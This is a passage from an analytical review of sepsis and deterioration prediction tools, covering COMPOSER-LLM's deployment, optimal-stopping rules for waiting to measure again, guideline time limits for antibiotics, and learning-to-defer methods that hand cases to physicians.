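That figure is too favorable. Both reviewers were study authors, and they judged whether infection was suspected, not whether the patient had one, although the study's abstract reports that 62% "had bacterial infections". The review is also partly circular. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the system alerts only if the language model finds a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes, so a physician reading the same notes should often find one too.

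An alert of this kind may still help if it speeds up treatment. But when the notes already mention a suspected infection, someone on the team has thought of it before the alert arrives. The review did not examine how many of the 31 patients were already getting the right care.

### Live use since August 2024

Neither test measured patient outcomes, and a system in silent mode could not have changed them. The two San Diego emergency departments switched from COMPOSER to COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024. A conference abstract, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), compares the periods before and after the switch, up to March 2025. Its main measure was the share of alerts that clinicians answered with "no infection suspected", which fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The drop remained after statistical adjustment for season, patients' other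 illnesses and the number of visits.

The new alert rule could produce much of this change by itself. Many alerts now require a suspicion of infection in the notes, and a clinician who has just recorded that suspicion is unlikely to answer that they don't suspect infection. So better acceptance could mean that the system is more accurate, or that it alerts later, after clinicians have reached the same conclusion.

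The alert counts are harder to reconcile with the silent test, which implied that alerts would fall by more than half. Instead, the monthly average rose from about 127 with COMPOSER (2,539 alerts in about 20 months) to about 247 with COMPOSER-LLM (1,978 in 8 months). At these rates, the monthly number of "no infection suspected" answers would have risen even though their share fell. Alerts may have been counted differently in the two periods, since Boussina and colleagues reported 235 a month for the first five months of COMPOSER alone. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the claim that COMPOSER-LLM reduces the number of false alerts in practice remains unconfirmed.

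The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 minutes before the change to 112 minutes after it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract presents this as evidence that the extra step did not delay treatment, but the times varied so widely that the comparison could have missed a modest delay or improvement. The abstract gives no results for deaths or organ failure. Shashikumar and Nemati had called for randomised trials to measure such outcomes, and a before-and-after comparison of clinicians' responses cannot replace one.

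## Waiting and measuring again before acting

When staff can't tell whether a patient is getting worse, they can often wait for the next set of readings before deciding. The new readings might make the answer clear, or the delay might only give the illness more time to progress. Statisticians call this an optimal-stopping problem, in which someone decides at each step whether to act on the current information or accept the risk of delay and measure again.

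### When waiting is worth the delay

This example uses the same illustrative penalties as the abstention rule, 10 for a missed case and 1 for a needless work-up, which put the threshold for a work-up at a risk of about 9%. Suppose also that waiting for the next results carries a penalty of 0.2.

Foo and Chang write the choice as a recursion:

V(t) = the smaller of ℓ(X(t)) and c(t) + E[V(t+1)]

V(t) is the lowest expected cost from step t onwards, and X(t) is the patient's current risk. ℓ(X) is the expected cost of the best immediate decision, which is 10X if that decision is silence and 1 − X if it is a work-up. c(t) is the cost of waiting one more step, and E is the average over the possible next results. At the last step waiting is no longer possible, so V equals ℓ, and earlier values of V are calculated backwards from there. Waiting is worthwhile only if the next results should lower the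 expected cost of the decision by more than the cost of the delay.

For a patient with a 10% risk, the expected loss is 0.9 from ordering a work-up now and 1 from leaving the patient alone. Suppose the next results will move the risk to either 2% or 30%. A calibrated risk must still average 10%, so the probability of the lower value is 5/7. At 2%, staff would leave the patient alone, with an expected loss of 0.2. At 30%, they would order the work-up, with an expected loss of 0.7. The weighted average is 0.34, which the delay raises to 0.54. Waiting is therefore better than acting now, which has an expected loss of 0.9.

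If the next results can only move the risk to 9.5% or 10.5%, staff will order the work-up either way. The average loss from the decision is still 0.9, and waiting raises the total to 1.1.

| Next results would move the risk to | Expected cost of the decision then | With the delay added | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% or 10.5% | 0.90 | 1.10 | Act now |
| 8% or 12% | 0.84 | 1.04 | Act now |
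| 5% or 15% | 0.68 | 0.88 | Wait, narrowly |
| 2% or 30% | 0.34 | 0.54 | Wait |
| 0% or 100% (a perfect test) | 0 | 0.20 | Wait |

Waiting can therefore be worthwhile only when the new data could change the decision, and even that isn't always enough. A fall to 8% would change the decision, but the benefit would be too small to make up for the delay. If the risk is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount, it has to move by at least 4.5 percentage points for waiting to be as good as deciding immediately.

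A fixed delay cost is a simplification. Delay mostly harms patients who are deteriorating, so its expected cost should rise with the risk. A cost of 0.2 at a 10% risk amounts to 2 units per deteriorating patient. At that rate, the expected cost is 0.6 at a 30% risk, and above a risk of one in three the delay would cost more than even a perfect test could save. This is a reason to allow sicker patients less time, as clinical guidelines do.

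Machine-learning researchers study the same trade-off under the name "early classification of time series". In *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026), the loss from answering at time t is the penalty for a wrong answer plus a delay penalty that normally grows with t. The model must answer by a fixed deadline, which a hospital would have to choose because a ward stay has no natural point at which an answer is due. *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) uses the same formulation, and both papers deal with conditions that change over time, as staffing does on a ward.

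When a model raises no alert on a ward patient, that is also a form of waiting, because the patient will be scored again anyway. Waiting is deliberate when someone has decided which measurement to get and how long to wait for it.

### Flat because nothing changed, or because nobody measured

Suppose the new results arrive and the risk is still 10%, and the consequences of waiting or acting are also unchanged. Even if waiting was worthwhile an hour ago, we can't assume it still is unless the next results are as likely to change the risk as the last ones were.

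Suppose staff expected a 60% chance that the results would move the risk to 2% or 30%, and a 40% chance of no change. The expected loss from waiting was then about 0.77, lower than the 0.9 from acting immediately. After seeing no change, staff have reason to think that another round is less likely to help. If they lower the chance of movement to 30%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.93 and they should act. The two options are equal when that chance is about 36%. The hour staff have already waited doesn't enter the calculation because they can't get it back.

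A flat trajectory based on fresh, informative measurements is therefore a reason to stop waiting. The next step depends on the level of risk. Under the costs used here, a work-up is the better choice for a patient who has stayed at 10%, and leaving the patient alone is better at 3%.

The opposite is true when the trajectory is flat only because the model has carried old values forward, since those scores don't indicate what a new measurement would find. In the earlier lactate example, the result would move a 10% risk to either 34% or 4%. The expected loss from waiting for it is about 0.65, including the delay, compared with 0.9 for acting at once. The result may well settle whether to act, which rescoring the old vital signs every 15 minutes cannot do.

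Staff can usually tell which situation they are in by checking the age of each input. They will find it harder to judge how much a new test is likely to change a patient's predicted risk. A hospital could estimate this from its own records by comparing patients' predicted risks before and after past tests. However, doctors tend to order lactate tests for patients who already worry them, so past results probably changed the predicted risk more than routine testing would.

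### Which test to order

The test that reduces uncertainty the most may not be the one that most improves the decision. Suppose one test would move a patient's risk from 40% to either 15% or 65%, and another would move a different patient's risk from 10% to either 5% or 15%. The first test removes nearly ten times as much uncertainty, measured by entropy, but it has no value for this decision because the first patient needs a work-up whatever the result. The second test could spare the other patient a work-up, and it lowers expected loss by 0.225, slightly more than the delay adds.

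The first test could still matter for another decision, such as which antibiotic to use. In practice, a work-up also consists largely of tests, so acting and measuring overlap. The recursion fits best when staff want to avoid acting needlessly, as with giving antibiotics, and can keep measuring in the meantime.

*Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international guideline on sepsis in adults, applies similar reasoning to new blood tests that measure the body's response to infection and sort patients into bands from low to very high risk. The guideline panel judged that these tests add little when the probability of sepsis is already above 90%. With a 9% threshold, a result would have to cut the odds of sepsis about 90-fold to change the decision for a patient at 90%, but only 2.5-fold for a patient at 20%. The tests should therefore be most useful for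 patients with intermediate probabilities of sepsis, but the panel found no studies of whether including them in a diagnostic strategy improves patients' outcomes.

Guidelines differ on procalcitonin, a substance in the blood that tends to rise in bacterial infections. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's (SCCM) *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggests deciding whether to start antibiotics by clinical evaluation without procalcitonin. A draft update from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2026), would have clinicians consider the test for patients at moderate or high risk, but it allows no extra time for the result. That makes sense if the test is meant to inform a later decision. SCCM suggests using procalcitonin together with clinical evaluation to decide when to stop antibiotics in some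 patients, and the first dose does not need to wait for a test used that way.

### When more information was worth its cost

Foo and Chang applied their framework to four existing datasets. They divided the information on each patient into three stages, trained a logistic regression at each stage, and added an assumed penalty for testing to the penalty for wrong decisions. They weighted a missed case 5 times as heavily as a false alarm in the first three datasets and 10 times as heavily in the intensive care dataset.

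| Dataset | Patients | Information added at each stage | Total cost at each stage | Cheapest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | Average cell measurements; their variability; the most abnormal values | 0.154, 0.152, 0.116 | Third |
| Heart disease | 303 | Resting examination; exercise test; imaging | 0.486, 0.444, 0.476 | Second |
| Diabetes | 768 | Glucose, body mass index and age; pregnancies and family history; blood pressure, skin thickness and insulin | 0.446, 0.447, 0.478 | First |
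| Death in hospital after admission to intensive care | 2,359 | Vital signs; laboratory results; age, sex and other admission details | 0.918, 0.921, 0.846 | Third |

The heart disease data best illustrate the difference between a better model and a better decision. Imaging raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.898, a clear improvement, but it lowered the cost of wrong decisions by only 0.008 and added 0.04 in testing costs. In the diabetes data, the first two stages were nearly tied, and the result depends on an assumed testing cost of 0.01. Moving to the second stage changed the decision for about 5% of patients. (Foo and Chang's text gives 2%, but in their table that figure belongs to the move from the second stage to the third.)

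In these results, everyone in a dataset has the same stopping point, although the recursion is meant for individuals. Imaging changed the decision for about 12% of the heart patients. Waiting for a scan might be worthwhile for patients near the threshold even though it isn't on average. Foo and Chang acknowledge this gap and describe their costs as illustrative.

The stages are also somewhat artificial. In the breast cancer data, all three sets of measurements summarise the same cells, and anyone who can calculate the average over a sample already has its most abnormal values. So the result doesn't really concern waiting.

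The intensive-care result is the closest to the problem on a ward, but it is also the weakest. Of these patients, 8.6% died. Even with all the inputs, the model flagged nearly everyone, with a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 12.6%. Flagging nobody would have given a penalty of 10 × 0.086 = 0.86, which is lower than the model's penalty at either of the first two stages and only slightly higher than its penalty at the third.

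The predicted risks were far too high. The published figures imply that first-stage predictions averaged about 44%, five times the actual death rate of 8.6%. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.180 at best. Assigning 8.6% to every patient would have achieved 0.079. Foo and Chang attribute the poor early results to vital signs and laboratory values that could not identify low-risk patients. Miscalibration seems a better explanation, because a calibrated model with no useful inputs would have predicted 8.6% for everyone, just below the 9.1% threshold, and flagged nobody.

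The experiment also added age and sex after the first stage, although hospitals know both on admission. Foo and Chang report that the full set of inputs still had the lowest cost when they moved age and sex to the first stage. But the probabilities were miscalibrated in either order, so the experiment is little help in deciding whether to wait for blood tests in intensive care.

### Models that learn when to commit

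The recursion requires good probabilities and an estimate of how they might change. An alternative is to train a model to detect when it has enough information. *DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) does this with a small language model that follows a medical conversation. After every two utterances, the model outputs either a diagnosis or "defer", which here means waiting for more of the conversation rather than handing the case to a clinician.

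The training conversations came with a final diagnosis but no record of when it became clear. Ge and colleagues estimated that moment as follows:

1. They set aside the opening of each conversation, such as the dispatch call and the main complaint, because a correct diagnosis that early is often a guess.
2. At every later point, they had a model propose eight diagnoses.
3. They took the earliest point from which at least six of the eight were always correct.
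4. They retrained the model on the conversations from that point onwards and repeated the process for as long as the estimated moment kept getting earlier without a loss of accuracy.

They then trained DoC to defer before this moment and to give the correct diagnosis after it. A second round of training rewarded it for complete sequences of decisions. A correct first diagnosis earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4.5 and never giving one lost 1.5, with further rewards for speed and for staying correct. These rewards serve much the same purpose as the costs in the recursion. When they are all added together, giving a diagnosis at the very end of a conversation usually scores better than giving none if the diagnosis has more than about a 36% chance of being right.

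| Test conversations | First diagnosis correct | Average point of first diagnosis | Wrong or withdrawn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ambulance simulations | 76.7% | 22% of the way through | 16.4% of outputs |
| 69 medical history interviews | 51.2% | 38.5% of the way through | 48.3% of outputs |

Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model not specially trained for the task, got more first diagnoses right (82.8% and 53.6%) but was wrong or withdrew its diagnosis slightly more often afterwards. DoC's advantage is therefore mostly that its diagnoses are more stable and that it uses a much smaller model.

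A clinician with emergency medical training also diagnosed the 60 ambulance cases from the transcripts. The clinician's first diagnosis came slightly earlier than DoC's and was right in 68.3% of cases, compared with 75.0% for DoC in this comparison. By the end of the conversation, the clinician was right in 90% of cases and DoC in 80%. The clinician's accuracy improved much more with the later information, which suggests that the clinician's first diagnoses came too soon.

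The same clinician rated DoC's behaviour as helpful in 35 cases, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20. The most common complaint was a wrong diagnosis (11 cases), followed by poor timing (6). These ratings are weak evidence about live use because they come from one person, who was judging recorded simulations and could see the correct answers. Still, the clinician rated DoC's behaviour as harmful in a third of the cases, which is concerning for a tool meant to assist in emergencies.

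DoC has a more basic limitation for patients with flat trajectories, because its training assumed that every conversation eventually becomes clear. Even when the labelling model never became reliably correct, Ge and colleagues used the true diagnosis as the final target, so the training data had no examples in which the right final answer was to keep withholding a diagnosis. A conversation also normally brings in new facts, while a ward model may rescore the same vital signs for hours. An early-warning model trained this way would need examples of patients whose risk stayed uncertain, along with a correct response to them.

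### Observation rules in clinical use

Hospitals already have rules for how long to wait before measuring a patient again, and most are simple. The NEWS2 schedule, for example, has staff measure more often as the score rises. At a score of 0, the Royal College of Physicians allows up to 12 hours between measurements. Experts chose the responses to each score by judgement.

The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) adds deadlines for the response. A patient with a new score of 5 or 6 should be assessed within 60 minutes. A patient with a new score of 7 or more should be assessed within 30 minutes and measured every 30 minutes at first, and a senior clinician should review the patient within an hour if there is no improvement.

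A patient with a flat trajectory, such as one who has been at 5 since yesterday, does not have a "new" score, and the clinician who assessed the patient may have set a different threshold for the next alarm. Raising the threshold avoids repeated calls for someone whose chronic lung disease always produces a high score, but it is risky for a patient who is failing to respond to treatment. For patients with chronic respiratory failure, the College wants a competent clinician to set the threshold on admission and review it every day.

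NICE has a more detailed rule for patients with a suspected or confirmed infection. NICE's *Suspected sepsis*, a flow chart from November 2025, sets these limits, with the time for antibiotics counted from the first NEWS2 score:

| NEWS2 score | Assessment | Antibiotics at the latest | Score again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Routine review | No fixed limit | With routine observations |
| 1 to 4 | Within 1 hour | 6 hours | Every 4 to 6 hours |
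| 5 or 6 | Within 1 hour | 3 hours | Every hour |
| 7 or more | Urgent | 1 hour | Every 30 minutes |

At a score of 5 or 6, staff take blood for lactate and cultures and start looking for the source of the infection. A clinician may delay antibiotics for up to three hours during these investigations. If lactate is above 2 mmol/L or there are signs of kidney injury, staff stop waiting and treat the patient as high-risk.

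A lack of improvement is also a reason to escalate. NICE's *Rationale and impact* explains that patients who may have an infection and are at moderate risk have a higher risk of poor outcomes if their score "remains the same or goes up", so a clinician trained in acute illness should see them again. This agrees with the optimal-stopping argument, because the tests and hourly scores should have shown some improvement by then, and if they haven't, another hour of the same is less likely to help.

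NICE also describes the 1-, 3- and 6-hour limits as maximums rather than targets, and says there should be no further delay once a clinician decides to give antibiotics. The committee adopted these limits by consensus because it had no direct evidence for them.

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign bases its time limits for antibiotics on how likely an infection is and whether the patient is in shock, or failing circulation. Prescott and colleagues recommend antibiotics within an hour for anyone who may be in septic shock, and for probable or definite sepsis even without shock. For possible sepsis without shock, they suggest investigating rapidly and, if the concern persists, giving antibiotics within three hours of the first suspicion. If an infection is unlikely and there is no shock, they suggest withholding antibiotics and monitoring the patient closely. The panel rated the certainty of the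 evidence for all of these timings as very low.

The two guidelines can disagree about the same patient. Someone with obvious pneumonia and a NEWS2 of 5 might have definite sepsis, which calls for antibiotics within an hour under the international guideline, while NICE would allow up to three hours. The shorter limit makes more sense here because the delay is meant to show whether the patient has a bacterial infection, and the clinician already knows that.

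Emergency departments have a similar middle category for chest pain. Rapid protocols measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, on arrival and again an hour or two later. Very low values make a heart attack unlikely, and high or quickly changing values make one likely. The remaining patients fall into an "observe" zone and usually get another troponin test and often a heart scan. A slightly raised value that stays the same tends to indicate long-standing heart damage rather than a new heart attack, which should make troponin rise or fall. A flat result is therefore informative, because the test could have changed the decision. These patients may still have a serious heart condition, so an unchanged troponin does not justify sending them home without an explanation for the raised value.

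### The harm from delay and from needless antibiotics

Prescott and colleagues relied mainly on a meta-analysis of 42 observational studies with 190,896 patients for their advice on antibiotic timing. They added two newer observational studies and two randomised trials. Patients who got antibiotics within one, three or six hours died less often than those who got them later, but the confidence intervals were wide and included the possibility of no difference. The link was strongest and most consistent in patients with septic shock.

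Observational studies can understate or overstate the harm of delaying antibiotics. Doctors treat the sickest patients first, which makes early antibiotics look worse than they are. Patients with vague symptoms get treatment late and may die more often for other reasons, which makes delay look more harmful than it is. Studies also measure delay from different starting points.

Neither randomised trial found that earlier treatment reduced deaths, but this gives only limited support for waiting. Most patients in the trials were not in shock, and the groups differed in timing by well under three hours. In one trial, ambulance crews gave antibiotics a median of 96 minutes earlier than the hospital would have. The relative risk of death within 28 days was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.24. Mortality in the comparison group was 8%, so the result is compatible with earlier treatment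 causing anything from about two fewer deaths per 100 patients to two more. The trial was too small to rule out one extra death per 100 patients from waiting, which would be a serious harm for a short delay.

Prescott and colleagues doubt that trials large enough to settle the question are feasible. For now, the evidence supports treating shock immediately and leaves clinicians a lot of room for judgement when patients are stable and may not have an infection.

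About 10% to 30% of patients whom doctors initially treat for sepsis turn out to have a non-infectious or non-bacterial illness. The proportion is presumably higher among those with only "possible" sepsis. The harms of needless treatment include side effects, antibiotic resistance and damage to normal gut bacteria. Prescott told CHEST Physician that doctors had long been told to give broad-spectrum antibiotics and not miss the likely cause, and that the harm from losing healthy gut bacteria is now better recognized.

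Some of these harms fall on future patients and are hard to weigh against the death of a current patient. The guideline has no common scale for them, so the 10 to 1 ratio used in the examples remains an assumption. Doubling the weight of a missed case to 20 would lower the threshold for acting from about 9% to about 5%. The recursion can show what a waiting rule depends on, but the current evidence is too weak to use it to calculate a time limit.

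Acting early can also destroy information. In 325 emergency patients with suspected severe sepsis, 31.4% of blood cultures taken before antibiotics were positive, compared with 19.4% of those taken a median of 70 minutes afterwards. Once antibiotics have been started, it is harder to identify the organism responsible or to tell whether there was one. Taking the cultures first avoids this and needs only a short delay. Prescott and colleagues add that taking cultures should not hold up treatment, particularly in patients with low blood pressure.

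They also cite an international expert panel, which advises hospitals where laboratory tests or scans are not readily available to give antibiotics without delay if sepsis is possible and the concern persists. The recursion gives the same answer, because a wait that will produce no new information adds a penalty for delay and doesn't change the decision.

### What a safe waiting rule must specify

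A rule that only tells staff to "keep monitoring" leaves out both sides of the comparison, because it identifies neither the information they are waiting for nor how much delay is acceptable. A safe rule has to state what to measure, by when, and what triggers escalation. For a patient with a suspected chest infection whose NEWS2 first reaches 5 at noon, the two guidelines together would give something like this:

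- At noon, staff take blood for lactate and cultures and start looking for the source of the infection.
- By 1 p.m., a clinician reviews the patient and the lactate result.
- Every hour, a nurse takes a new set of vital signs and recalculates the score.
- If the lactate is above 2, there are signs of kidney injury or the score reaches 7, staff treat the patient as high-risk straight away. If the score has not improved, the nurse calls the clinician back.
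- By 3 p.m., the patient gets antibiotics unless the clinician no longer suspects an infection.

New measurements must be able to change the plan. Another pulse reading is worth taking if a rise would trigger treatment, but it can't replace a lactate test that nobody has ordered. Recalculating a score from old values does not count as a new measurement.

The deadline must run from a fixed starting point. NICE counts from the first NEWS2 score on arrival or when the patient deteriorates on the ward, and the international guideline counts from the first suspicion of sepsis. If the deadline restarted with every new score, a patient whose score stayed at 5 could wait for days without the deadline passing. The same could happen with a model that rescores patients every 15 minutes and recommends waiting each time.

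The triggers should include a flat score and missing data, as well as a rising score. If staff cannot get a reading with working equipment, the Royal College of Physicians calls for an immediate response, because the patient's condition may be the reason. If the equipment is missing, staff should calculate the score from the data they have, record it as incomplete and consider responding at a lower threshold. Similarly, if a laboratory result has not arrived by the deadline, the clinician should decide without it, because it was only worth waiting for until then.

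## Handing the decision to a physician

When a model abstains or a deadline for new results passes, somebody still has to decide what to do. Abstaining on low confidence assumes that a clinician will do better than an unsure model. In learning to defer, the system instead estimates how likely the model and the physician each are to be right about a particular patient, and hands the case to the physician if the physician is more likely to be right.

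### Comparing the model with the physician

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the idea in *Predict Responsibly*, and Mozannar and Sontag developed a widely used way to train it in 2020. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the objective as:

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) × 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) × 1{m ≠ y}]

Here x is the patient's data, y is the true outcome, h(x) is the model's prediction and m is the physician's. r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and each 1{...} equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The formula therefore counts the errors of whoever makes the decision. The rule that minimises it is to defer when:

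P(m = y | x) ≥ the largest P(y | x)

The left side is the probability that the physician is right about a patient with these data. The right side is the probability of the most likely outcome, which equals the model's confidence if the model is well calibrated.

Suppose a model that abstains when its confidence is below 80% is used to assess two patients. Patient A has an unusual mix of chronic illnesses, and the doctor on call has never met her. Patient B has a fast pulse, and his doctor knows he has just been walking in the corridor.

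| | Model's chance of being right | Physician's chance of being right | Confidence rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 70% | 60% | Physician decides | Model decides |
| Patient B | 90% | 97% | Model decides | Physician decides |

The confidence rule produces an expected 0.50 errors over the two patients (0.40 + 0.10), and learning to defer produces 0.33 (0.30 + 0.03). If the physician were right 80% of the time with every kind of patient, the two rules would be identical. Learning to defer helps only if physicians are better with some patients than with others and the model can learn which from the data.

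Training requires a smoother formula than a count of errors, which changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "defer" to the outcomes the model scores. Training raises the score of the true outcome on every case, and also raises the score of "defer" on cases the physician got right. In use, the system defers whenever "defer" has the highest score.

This method needs a record of what the physician predicted for each past patient, including patients nobody was worried about. Hospitals record treatments and outcomes but rarely record physicians' predictions.

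Counting all errors equally also suits a ward badly, since always predicting "no deterioration" would be right about nearly every reading. The same comparison works with costs. Take the earlier penalties of 10 for a missed case and 1 for a needless work-up, and suppose that a review costs 0.2. Suppose also that the physician recognises 80% of the patients who will deteriorate and 90% of those who won't. At a risk of p, the expected cost of deferring is:

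10 × 0.2p + 1 × 0.1(1 − p) + 0.2 = 0.3 + 1.9p

Deferring to the physician therefore has the lowest expected cost when the patient's risk is between 3.7% and 24%. With the same review cost, Chow's rule gave a range of 2% to 80%, but it assumed a reviewer who never errs. This physician would send away one in five of the patients who need help, so above 24% it is better to work up every patient. The right range for deferral depends heavily on the physician's accuracy, so someone has to measure it.

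### How well clinicians predict deterioration

In *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness* (Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues, 2023), a research assistant asked staff on the general medical ward of a Toronto hospital which of their patients were likely to die or need intensive care during the stay. The assistant visited on weekdays from April to August 2019 and collected 3,374 predictions about 960 hospitalisations from 23 attending physicians, 20 residents and 129 nurses. The hospital had no early-warning system at the time, so no score influenced the answers.

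The researchers compared these answers with the predictions of a neural network trained on 22,361 earlier admissions. For each clinician's prediction, they used the highest risk the model had predicted in the previous 48 hours. The AUROC was 0.77 for the model, 0.64 for the clinicians and 0.60 for NEWS.

Those figures make the clinicians look worse than they were, because the clinicians answered only yes or no while the model ranked patients on a continuous scale. The AUROC of a yes-or-no answer is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. If the model's output is also reduced to yes or no at its alert threshold, the published counts give it an AUROC of about 0.61, slightly below the clinicians' 0.64.

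The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, is a fairer comparison because it uses yes-or-no answers from both the model and the clinicians. The model scored 0.32, the clinicians 0.33 and NEWS 0.12. The model was better at predicting transfers to intensive care, and physicians were better at predicting deaths. Four of the investigators had co-invented a similar system that a start-up later acquired, which is a possible conflict of interest, but the model did no better than the clinicians on F1 score.

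The two often flagged different patients. To compare them, Verma and colleagues drew one clinician's prediction per hospitalisation, repeated the draw 500 times and took the median results:

| Who predicted high risk | Patients | Died or went to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | 60.0% |
| Only the model | 23 | 34.8% |
| Only the clinician | 54 | 26.5% |
| Neither | 872 | 3.7% |

If staff treated a patient as high-risk whenever either the clinicians or the model did, they would detect 49% of the deaths and transfers, 16 percentage points more than clinicians alone and 24 more than the model alone. A third of the flags would be right. This is evidence for using both judgments on every patient, which differs from deferral, where only one of them decides each case. If the model wrongly keeps a case instead of deferring it, the patient never benefits from the clinician's opinion. The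 table also implies that both missed about half of the patients who deteriorated.

Clinicians performed better in other research. Verma and colleagues cite AUROC values from 0.70 to 0.85 for physicians and nurses, but the underlying studies tested predictions of outcomes such as readmission to intensive care, death from sepsis and survival six months after intensive care, not deterioration on a general ward. Verma and colleagues also report that simple scores generally predict hospital deaths less accurately than clinicians do, and that two small studies found machine-learning models equal or superior to physicians. In *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, Burger, Pasquier and colleagues report early results in which models predicted imminent circulatory and respiratory failure notably better than clinicians did.

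### Whether clinicians do better when the model is unsure

Comparing the average accuracy of physicians and the model is not enough to determine whether deferral works, because a deferral rule sends physicians a selected group of patients. If those patients are hard for everyone to assess, physicians may do no better on them than the model, even if physicians are more accurate overall.

In the Toronto study, among patients below the model's alert threshold, 26.5% of those whom a clinician flagged died or needed intensive care, compared with 3.7% of the rest. Above the threshold, the rates were 60% and 35%. So the clinicians' judgment added information to the model's score on both sides of the threshold. But these groups combine patients near the threshold with patients far from it, and the researchers did not report how accurate clinicians were for the uncertain patients near it.

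Clinicians can probably help with uncertain patients because they can see distress and overall appearance, as *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* points out, and they know why the patient came in. This information could explain why a risk score has stayed at a middle value all day. But some illnesses have no signs yet that anyone could detect, which may have been true of many undecided patients in the CPMORS study.

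A hospital could find out with a fairly simple study. Before staff see the score, someone would ask them for a probability of deterioration for a random sample of patients, with extra patients from the middle range. Researchers have collected similar judgements before:

- Brabrand (2015), in *Admission to intensive care can be reliably predicted using only clinical judgment*, had nurses and physicians at a Danish admission unit estimate each new patient's chance of going to intensive care, from 0 to 100%.
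- Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, had nurses on four wards record their worry on a five-point scale at the start of every shift and whenever it changed.

The nurses' records covered 31,159 patient-shifts but only 169 deteriorations, or about one in 184. A study restricted to uncertain patients would have a higher rate of deterioration but fewer patients, so it would probably need to include several hospitals or run for a long time.

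### Sequential Learning-to-Defer

The basic rule treats each score as a separate case. On a ward, today's decision affects which patient the staff will face tomorrow, and deferring too late can be useless. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, developed a rule for this problem. Their Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD) applies to a system that recommends treatments, and at each step it compares deferring now with deferring one step later. It defers when:

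P(V(model now) < V(clinician now) − c) > τ

V is the expected total benefit to the patient from this step onwards. The current treatment is chosen by the model in "model now" and by the clinician in "clinician now". After that, both options continue with the same mixture of model and clinician decisions, including any later deferrals. c is the penalty for a deferral, and τ is the required confidence that deferring is worthwhile.

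The method works as follows:

1. It estimates from past records how patients' conditions change after each treatment, separately for each time step.
2. Since the records leave these estimates uncertain, it draws many plausible versions of them.
3. Starting from the last time step and working backwards, it calculates both values of V in every version.
4. It counts the versions in which deferring now is better by more than c, and defers if their share exceeds τ.

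Suppose c is 0.5 and, in one version, the clinician's choice is worth 8.0 and the model's is worth 7.8. The gain of 0.2 is less than c, so this version counts against deferral. If the gain exceeds 0.5 in 70 of 100 versions, the system defers if τ is 0.6 but not if it is 0.8. Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller c in critical care than in chronic care, which makes the system defer more readily in critical care.

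The first test of SLTD used an artificial problem with eight states and 15 time steps. One state carried a penalty of 5 and the others a reward of 1. The model made poor choices in three states that came before the penalty state, and the better action switched halfway through. SLTD deferred in those three states, while there was still time to avoid the penalty. A version that considered only the immediate reward deferred once it had reached the penalty state.

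The other tests used a simulator of type 1 diabetes and the records of 32,960 people with HIV. The table gives the average value each approach achieved, with the share of decisions it deferred in brackets. Values are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Model alone | Clinician alone | Mozannar and Sontag | Madras and colleagues | SLTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | −1.80 | 5.49 | 6.37 (47%) | 5.73 (100%) | 8.03 (51%) |
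| Diabetes simulator | 13.20 | 34.24 | −15.16 (1%) | 35.39 (33%) | 36.93 (40%) |
| HIV, first case | 5.84 | 14.12 | 3.82 (29%) | 3.33 (40%) | 14.79 (34%) |
| HIV, second case | 3.29 | 5.63 | 4.73 (42%) | 4.97 (36%) | 8.75 (46%) |

SLTD had the highest value in every test, though in the first HIV case its error margin overlapped with that of the clinician alone. Its main advantage there was that it deferred only a third of the decisions to the clinician. Looking ahead made little difference in the diabetes test, where the version that considered only the immediate reward reached 36.82. Insulin acts within hours, so the immediate reward captures most of its effect. None of these values subtract a penalty for deferring.

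These tests used substitutes for human clinicians. In the diabetes simulator, the substitute was a second algorithm that had learned to treat the changing patient and sometimes chose at random. In the HIV tests, deferring meant switching to a treatment from medical guidelines or from the researchers' clinical collaborators. None of the tests involved early warning, where the system recommends no treatment and the main decision is whether someone should see the patient.

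SLTD also assumes that after a deferral the clinician acts as in the past records. Joshi and colleagues assume this for simplicity and leave large departures from it to future work. On a ward, the assumption could fail for at least two reasons. The physicians in the records were not told that a model was undecided, and being told may change what they do. They had also chosen which patients to see, and a system that sends them many extra cases changes their workload.

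Like the cost-based rule, SLTD can keep deferring a patient with a flat trajectory to a physician, because each deferral lasts only one time step. Preventing this would require the patient's recorded state to include any recent physician review and its conclusion.

SLTD gives the physician some information about why it deferred. It splits the uncertainty about a patient's outcome into a part that more training data would reduce and a part that reflects how unpredictable the patient's course is. In one example from the artificial problem and one from the diabetes simulator, the reducible part was only about 1% of the total. More training data would hardly have helped the model with these cases, but a different treatment might have reduced the uncertainty.

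### Deferring the simple cases

*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that recommends antibiotics for urinary tract infections. It can defer to physicians on simple cases, where they typically do well. This is almost the opposite of an abstention rule, because the model makes recommendations in the cases where it can add more.

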